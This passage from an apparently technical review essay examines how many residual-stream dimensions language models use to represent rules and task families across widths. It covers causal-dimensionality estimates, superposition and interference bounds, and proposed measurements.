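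Sarkar and Deka also report a participation ratio of about 280, which they call a lower bound. They compute it from the features' effect scores rather than from the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_L$, and they acknowledge that they have not proved it must be smaller than $\kappa$. The true value therefore may not lie between the two figures.

Sarkar and Deka's own checks raise doubts about whether counting features measures dimension. Several features can lie along nearly the same direction, and with a different set of autoencoders the count reached 28,801 in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka attribute the high count to larger dictionaries activating more features per token, and in their main experiment they used autoencoders matched for the number of features active per token. They also built an artificial data set with 50 known causal directions in 64 dimensions, and the autoencoders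 recovered none of those directions in 24 runs.

The 4.35-fold growth also depends on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the number of causally active features rose 21-fold, faster than the number that fire, and the result failed a robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance. The growth was 3.1-fold with a threshold three times higher and 4.4-fold with one ten times higher. The gap between the two counts is therefore well supported only for the features with the strongest effects.

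### What two models can show

Sarkar and Deka also claim that causal dimensionality does not change with model size. They found 328 causally active features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. But they set the threshold separately in each model, at the score that 2% of its 16,384 features exceed, so every model would give 328. They acknowledge this and base their claim on the distribution of the scores instead.

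In the 2B model, 336 features passed the 9B model's threshold, so the cutoff for the top 2% is almost the same in both models. The two models' counts stayed within 5% of each other when the threshold was ten times higher or lower. These similarities describe feature scores at only one dictionary size, so they don't show where the count would level off in the larger model.

Comparing two models can't establish invariance, because a match might be a coincidence at those two sizes. A difference could refute it, but a small one might be chance. Sarkar and Deka tested only one dictionary size on the 9B model, so they have no estimate of $\kappa$ for it to compare with 1,990. They say that a full set of dictionaries would be needed.

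Their two main conclusions are also in tension. They consider the ratio of $\kappa$ to width, 0.86, more reliable than the figure of 1,990 for $\kappa$ itself. If the ratio were the same in the larger model, $\kappa$ would grow in proportion to width, reaching about 3,100. The ratio would instead fall to 0.56 if $\kappa$ stayed at 1,990. Counts fixed at 328 cannot be used to tell which of these happens.

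Another difficulty is that the definition gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. After "She poured the milk into the", only a few tokens, such as "cup" and "glass", are plausible. A small change in the difference between their scores can determine which one the model outputs, whereas a much larger change among implausible tokens has almost no effect. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this at the last layer of ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

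Xu ranked the directions of the final residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them and took the weakest 5%. In each text, Xu replaced the activation's component in those directions with its average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. Replacing this component moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and the model's error on the actual next token several times as much. The weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two most probable tokens.

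A count based on the size of logit changes, such as $\kappa$, can therefore give little weight to directions that decide between likely answers. Sarkar and Deka's feature scores use the divergence between probability distributions instead, so their estimate may not converge to the quantity they define. Xu measured only the last layer, and the mismatch could be larger or smaller in the middle layers.

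Even a precise value of $\kappa$ would describe generic text rather than a rule. Sarkar and Deka treat it as an upper limit for all the tasks in the text combined. In the small model Pythia-70m, they compared their scores with a published set of 56 features involved in subject–verb agreement. On sentences written to test agreement, 55 of the 56 scored in the top 5%. On generic text, the method recovered only 4% of them. A single task may involve far fewer directions than $\kappa$, and a measurement on generic text can miss most of them.

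### Where size makes a difference

Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, trained five small transformers from scratch, with widths of 128, 192, 320, 512 and 768, on the same eight tasks, such as sorting numbers and modular arithmetic. Billa recorded the final layer's activations on 200 examples of each task and computed RankMe, a variant of the entropy rank that gives weak directions more weight by using singular values instead of eigenvalues.

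Early in training, RankMe fell sharply on every task and then recovered. The minimum averaged 2.1 for modular arithmetic and was almost the same in all five models. It averaged 3.9 for addition and varied somewhat more. It averaged 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting, and rose with model size on both. Billa proposes that a task with a compact solution has the same minimum at every size. Numbers in modular arithmetic, for example, fit on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. On tasks that need more dimensions, larger models may preserve more of them.

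The timing makes this explanation doubtful. RankMe reached its minimum within the first 200 training steps. On the middle difficulty level, the models needed 4,500 to 16,000 steps to answer 10% of modular arithmetic problems correctly, and at least 40,000 for multiplication. A model that cannot yet do modular arithmetic has presumably not arranged the numbers on a circle to do it. RankMe had risen to 8–12 for addition and above 15 for multiplication by the time the models began to succeed.

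The minimum is also constant only near the output. In the first layer, the lowest value for modular arithmetic was 8.2 at width 192, 10.4 at width 320 and 14.8 at width 512, so whether the dimension appears to grow with size on this task depends on which layer is measured. In both layers, the activations vary with the inputs and answers of a single task, so even this experiment does not measure how many dimensions distinguish one rule from another.

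In pretrained models, size can change how activations align with the output layer even when the number of dimensions stays the same. Weilun Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* introduces Subspace PGA, which tests whether the distances between a layer's activations are preserved better in the subspace the unembedding is most sensitive to than in random subspaces of the same size.

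Xu applied the measure to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to three models from other families. At intermediate layers, the match was well above chance in all of them. In the Pythia models with widths of up to 1,024, the match at late layers weakened during training, even as the models got better at predicting text. In those with widths of 2,048 or more, it persisted throughout training. Xu attributes the weakening to a few dominant directions that rotated away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the match, so the structure had remained in the other directions.

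The result does not contradict Guda's, because all 18 of Guda's models have widths of at least 2,880, which puts them on the large side of Xu's boundary. It does show that a pattern found by studying only large models may not hold in small ones. The boundary is uncertain because no Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, and because parameter count and depth also change along the series. Xu's later paper on the unembedding's smallest singular directions addresses a different question and does not return to this split in its main text.

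The dominant directions could also lower a small model's participation ratio, so dimension could appear to grow with model size. According to Xu, measures based only on the spectrum miss the difference between small and large models because they don't record where the high-variance directions point.

The number of usable dimensions seems to increase with model size for at least one behaviour, refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger Qwen 2.5 models support more refusal-related dimensions.

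The trend goes the other way for the weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to random subspaces of the weights and looked for the smallest one that gave 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. Larger pretrained models tended to need fewer dimensions. This number measures how many independent adjustments a model needs to learn a task. A large model that can almost do the task already may need only a few, however many dimensions its activations use while doing it. So this result isn't evidence that larger models represent rules in fewer dimensions.

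### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have used interventions to measure the dimension of one fixed rule, or one fixed family of rules, across a full series of model widths. Shai and colleagues used the same task in models up to width 480, but they measured dimension from variance rather than by intervention. The patching studies of different models used different tasks.

*Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* compares subspaces across several Gemma and Qwen models. It tests how well a small set of sparse-autoencoder features can reproduce subspaces found by distributed alignment search, an intervention method. Model size alone did not determine how well the features could do this. Two geometric properties of the autoencoder's directions, one of which is how closely they line up with the subspace, predicted most of the variation between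 cases. But ease of reproduction is a different measure from dimension, since a ten-dimensional subspace could be easy to express with existing features in one model and hard in another.

A direct measurement would also have to account for differences in ability between models. A small model may fail at a rule that a large one follows almost perfectly, and a weak representation can produce a low count because there is little effect to transfer. Using only the queries that every model answers correctly would reduce this problem but restrict the test to easy cases. Some rules, such as copying a word or naming a capital, may be simple enough for the smallest models in a series. For families of rules such as "add 1" to "add 30", the usable range of model widths could be much narrower.

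## What the measured dimensions imply for how many rules a model can hold

Families of rules in trained networks often share directions in the residual stream. If each family needed $k$ dimensions to itself, the number of families that fit would be the width divided by $k$. With sharing, a model can store far more rules than that, and the tighter limit is on how many it can use at the same time.

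### Subspaces with no shared directions

Suppose a model keeps $N$ families of rules in $N$ subspaces of $k$ dimensions each, all at right angles to one another. Taking $k$ orthonormal directions from each subspace gives $Nk$ mutually orthogonal directions, and a stream of width $d$ has room for only $d$ of those. If $k$ grows with width as $k = c\,d^{\,a}$, it follows that

$$N \le \frac{d}{k} = \frac{d^{\,1-a}}{c}.$$

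The table starts from $k = 70$ at width 4,096, which is close to the 73 dimensions that Tang and colleagues found for 34 relations in Llama-3-8B.

| How $k$ grows with width | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($a = 0$) | 58 | 117 | 234 |
| As the square root ($a = 1/2$) | 58 | 82 | 117 |
| In proportion ($a = 1$) | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Doubling a model's width therefore doubles the number of families that fit if $k$ stays constant, but adds none if $k$ grows in proportion to width. To tell the first two rows apart at width 8,192, a researcher would have to distinguish a 70-dimensional subspace from a 99-dimensional one.

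The numbers in the table are counts of rule families, each of which can include many rules. If each of the 58 subspaces held 34 relations, as Tang's does, the model would have room for 1,972 relations.

### Subspaces that nearly avoid each other

Two subspaces can overlap slightly without much harm. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, a common measure of their overlap is

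$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 .$$

The overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces is the average share of a vector's squared length that falls inside one subspace when the vector is drawn from the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. For two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the average overlap is $k/d$, because a random unit vector has, on average, $1/d$ of its squared length along each direction. Two random 73-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream therefore overlap by 1.8% on average.

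The average overlap is $k/d$, the inverse of the orthogonal limit, so it depends on the same exponent. When the width $d$ doubles, the overlap halves if $k$ stays constant, falls by 29% if $k$ grows as the square root of $d$, and stays the same if $k$ grows in proportion to $d$.

Allowing a small overlap greatly increases the number of directions that fit. The dot product of two random unit vectors falls outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/2}$. Among $n$ vectors there are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so a set in which every pair stays within the range must exist as long as

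$$n \le e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this guarantees about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and about 780 million at width 8,192. Doubling the width squares the number of directions but at most doubles the number of orthogonal subspaces. Engels and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how many nearly orthogonal subspaces, rather than single directions, fit in a given width.

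However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that keeping each pair of directions well separated doesn't guarantee that a network can read back a sum of several. For example, any one of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane is easy to recognize, but all three add up to zero, which is the same activation as when none is present.

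### Superposition and interference

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to use this extra room. The networks were trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When most features were inactive on most inputs, the trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions, an arrangement called superposition.

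Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active 5% of the time, both are active on 0.25% of inputs. The decoder has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

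The cost of superposition is interference, meaning that the readout for one feature also picks up other active features. For tasks, suppose that $s$ of them are active at once, each with a vector of length 1 in its own random $k$-dimensional subspace. The other tasks then add an average squared length of

$$(s-1)\,\frac{k}{d}$$

inside any one task's subspace. With $k = 73$ and $d = 4{,}096$, one other task adds 1.8% of the signal's squared length, nine add 16%, and 56 add 100%. The orthogonal limit of about $d/k$ thus returns as the number of tasks that can be active together before the interference is as strong as the signal. The total number of stored tasks doesn't appear in the formula.

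Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a more general version of this result for features that take up one direction each. They ask what width lets a fixed linear readout recover each of $n$ features to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, whichever $s$ of them are active. If the overlap between any two directions is at most $\varepsilon/s$, the total interference cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. Random directions achieve this at a width of about $s^2\log n$, ignoring a factor that depends on $\varepsilon$. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better, because the width must be at least on the order of

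$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{n}{s}.$$

For a fixed number $s$ of features active together, the total number of features $n$ can therefore grow exponentially with width. For a fixed $n$, doubling the width raises $s$ by a factor of about 1.4. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activation needs a width of about $s\log(n/s)$, but a transformer layer does not run such a search in one step. These guarantees cover every combination of active features, so a trained model may need less width for the combinations that occur in real text.

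An ordinary prompt has only one active rule, which suggests that rules rarely interfere with each other. The residual stream also carries words, positions and topics, which all contribute to $s$ and probably cause most of the interference with a rule's representation.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested prompts that call for several rules. Each prompt mixed examples of three or four tasks, such as naming a country's capital, naming its continent and capitalizing its name. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B each gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two of the tasks. The models split the probability unevenly, although every task had 20 examples, and tasks that asked for a word's last letter got almost none. Xiong and colleagues could reproduce the effect with a weighted average of the separate task vectors. They also report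 that larger models can perform more tasks in parallel. This could be because the tasks interfere less with each other in larger models, or because larger models are better at each task.

### Why families can share dimensions

The $d/k$ count applies to variables that a network must track at the same time and independently, such as the five processes in Shai's experiments, each of which had its own subspace. Rules are different because a model that has to give a country's capital usually doesn't have to give its currency at the same time.

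Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion makes superposition work. They trained a toy network of the same kind with 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. At most one feature in each group was active at a time, and the two groups were independent. The network put each group in a five-dimensional subspace orthogonal to the other. Dividing 12 by 5 gives room for two subspaces, which matches the number of groups, but the network stored 40 features in them.

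If rules behave like the features within a group, a model could keep a very large number of them in one subspace, limited by how finely later layers can distinguish its points. With 21 distinguishable values per coordinate, for example, a six-dimensional subspace has about 86 million distinguishable points, far more than the 30 addition rules that Hu and colleagues studied. A layer is unlikely to tell all of these points apart accurately, but the calculation shows why a six-dimensional subspace could hold more than six rules.

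Huang and Hahn also looked for groups in pretrained models. Their method rotates the activation space and divides it into orthogonal parts so that, within each part, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. In GPT-2 small, separate parts represented the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked it to complete the same sentence. At one layer, a part with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions affected whether the model used what it had learned in training, and another part with 64 affected whether it copied from the prompt.

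These sizes can be larger than the minimum number of dimensions needed, because the method starts from parts of at least 32 dimensions and merges those that share too much information. It therefore cannot isolate a six-dimensional variable. The method also forces the parts to be orthogonal, so orthogonality is an assumption in the pretrained models, although it was a result in the toy network.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features tend to occur together, overlap between their directions can make each easier to reconstruct, especially if a network has few dimensions or its training penalizes large weights. Two rules that both require a number as the answer could share a "number" direction in the same way. Adding their separate dimension counts would then count that direction twice.

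The estimate $d/k$ is too low when rules share dimensions. Tang's 34 relations, for example, fit together in 73 dimensions, but would take up 2,482 of the stream's 4,096 if each needed its own 73. A researcher can measure sharing by estimating a subspace for each family separately, then one for all the families pooled. If the pooled subspace has far fewer dimensions than the separate subspaces added together, the families share many of them.

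### How interference changes with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether interference could explain why larger language models make better predictions. They used a variant of the toy network in which some features are more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and how fast its error fell with width depended on the frequencies of the features it left out. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, and its error was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of frequency distributions.

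The explanation is geometric. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared dot product between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)},$$

which is close to $1/d$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Random vectors have an average of exactly $1/d$. Summing over the $k$ directions of a subspace gives the $k/d$ overlap of random subspaces.

Liu and colleagues then examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as $1/d$. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as width to the power $-0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted $-1$.

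We can learn little from the first of these results about what training achieves, because any well-spread set of vectors would come close to $1/d$. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is 92% of the value for random vectors. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models also have more layers and parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers between the embedding and the output also contribute to the error, and suggest that this contribution may fall at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the match has not yet been established. The measured vectors represent output tokens, and nobody appears to have made the same measurement for rule subspaces.

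A follow-up suggests that added width does different things at different sizes. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, gave the toy network 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some of the features and ignored the rest, even though all were equally important. As the width grew, the network represented more of them, until at a critical width it represented all of them. Beyond that point, more width only reduced the interference, and the error fell as $1/d$. The critical width grows in proportion to

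$$\bar s\,\log\frac{n}{\bar s},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average number of active features. The critical width exists because ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, while the interference from representing it gets weaker as the width grows. When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones were the last that the network represented. Above the critical width, doubling the number of active features nearly quadrupled the error.

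For language models, Guo and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Models below a critical width, which had the predicted form, reached an error floor that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. This evidence is indirect, because an error floor doesn't show which features are missing.

Two experiments with small networks separate some of the effects of width. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed consistently reduced interference and improved accuracy, especially when there were many features per neuron. Extra parameters cannot explain this benefit. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), small networks learned artificial languages with planted effects of the individual item, its class, and the interaction between the two. In wider networks that use ReLU,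 a function that sets negative values to zero, the item and class effects shared fewer directions. The wider networks also represented more of the complex interactions, which narrow networks partly lost.

### A small subspace can belong to a large circuit

A rule's representation specifies the computation, but later layers must still carry it out. The six dimensions in each of the attention heads Hu studied specify which number to add, and other parts of the network must combine that number with the query. For "translate into French", a single direction could select the task, but the vocabulary needed to carry it out takes up many weights.

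Shi and colleagues review a 2024 theorem by Adler and Shavit that quantifies this difference. The task is to compute $n$ outputs, each of which is "yes" exactly when both inputs in a particular pair are "yes". If only a few outputs are "yes" at a time, storing the results takes on the order of $\log n$ dimensions. A network design that can compute any requested list of $n$ such outputs needs on the order of $n\log n$ bits of parameters. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, this requires a width on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs take about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 to compute.

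This theorem implies that the number of outputs a network can compute grows roughly as the square of its width, as does the number of weights per layer, while the number it can store grows exponentially with width. The theorem covers a design that must handle any list of pairs, so one particular list may need a much smaller network. Still, a language model may run out of weights for carrying out rules long before it runs out of directions for labelling them.

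Xiong and colleagues prove a theorem about tasks with a similar division of resources. They construct a seven-layer transformer that performs $K$ tasks at once. The required width depends on the size of the inputs and, logarithmically, on the length of the prompt, but not on $K$, while the number of attention heads per layer equals $K$. The construction shows that such weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

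A compact vector at one position may also hold only part of a rule. When Li and colleagues patched in a vector at the colon, it was enough for only the first of several answers. Patching the commas between answers with vectors from the matching commas of an intact prompt worked better for the later answers, but accuracy stayed below that for single tasks. Counting dimensions only at the colon would therefore have missed what the model needs for the rest of the rule.

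### What a constant dimension could mean

If a family of rules takes up the same number of dimensions at every width, a wider model has more dimensions left over. It could use them to hold more rules, hold the same rules with less interference, or do computation unrelated to rules.

The first two possibilities exclude each other only if subspaces have to be orthogonal. In superposition, the average overlap between random subspaces is $k/d$ however many there are, so a wider model can hold more rules and also have less interference. Guo's toy network suggests that extra width first adds missing features and later reduces the interference between them. If the same holds for rules, extra width adds rules below a critical width and reduces interference above it, and a model may be above that width for common rules but still below it for rare ones.

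Existing measurements in pretrained models do not show which of the three possibilities is correct. Guda found that the number of main directions of variation did not increase with width, but this fits all three, because the directions left over from one set of prompts would also contain the subspaces of every rule those prompts did not test. Knowing whether causal dimensionality grows with width would not be enough either, since it would rise with more rules or with more of any other computation. Interference could also change even if dimension stayed the same, if the representations align differently with the output layer, as Xu observed in the Pythia models.

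A test would need the same long list of rule families at every width, including rare ones. With only capitals and antonyms on the list, even a narrow model might already hold everything, and the test could not detect an increase. Three measurements would then help to separate the possibilities:

- The number of families that the model can follow, and whose subspace transfers the rule when patched into another prompt. This number should rise with width if wider models hold more rules.
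- The loss of accuracy when a researcher patches in one task and adds the vectors of 1, 2, 4 or 8 unrelated tasks. If extra width reduces interference, wider models should tolerate more added vectors.
- The effect of removing the directions outside the pooled subspace of all the families. If the extra width serves other computation, the first two measurements should stay about the same across widths, while removing these directions should damage more abilities unrelated to the rules in wider models.

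Measuring the overlap between subspaces would also be useful, but only in comparison with $k/d$, the overlap expected from random placement. If $k$ is constant, this expected overlap halves when the width doubles. A faster fall in the measured overlap would suggest that training actively separates the families in wider models.

A wider pretrained model may also follow more rules because it has more weights to carry them out. Researchers could rule out this explanation by training models that differ only in width, with the same data and number of nonzero weights, as in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They may be able to afford this only for small models, which might all be below the critical width for most rules.
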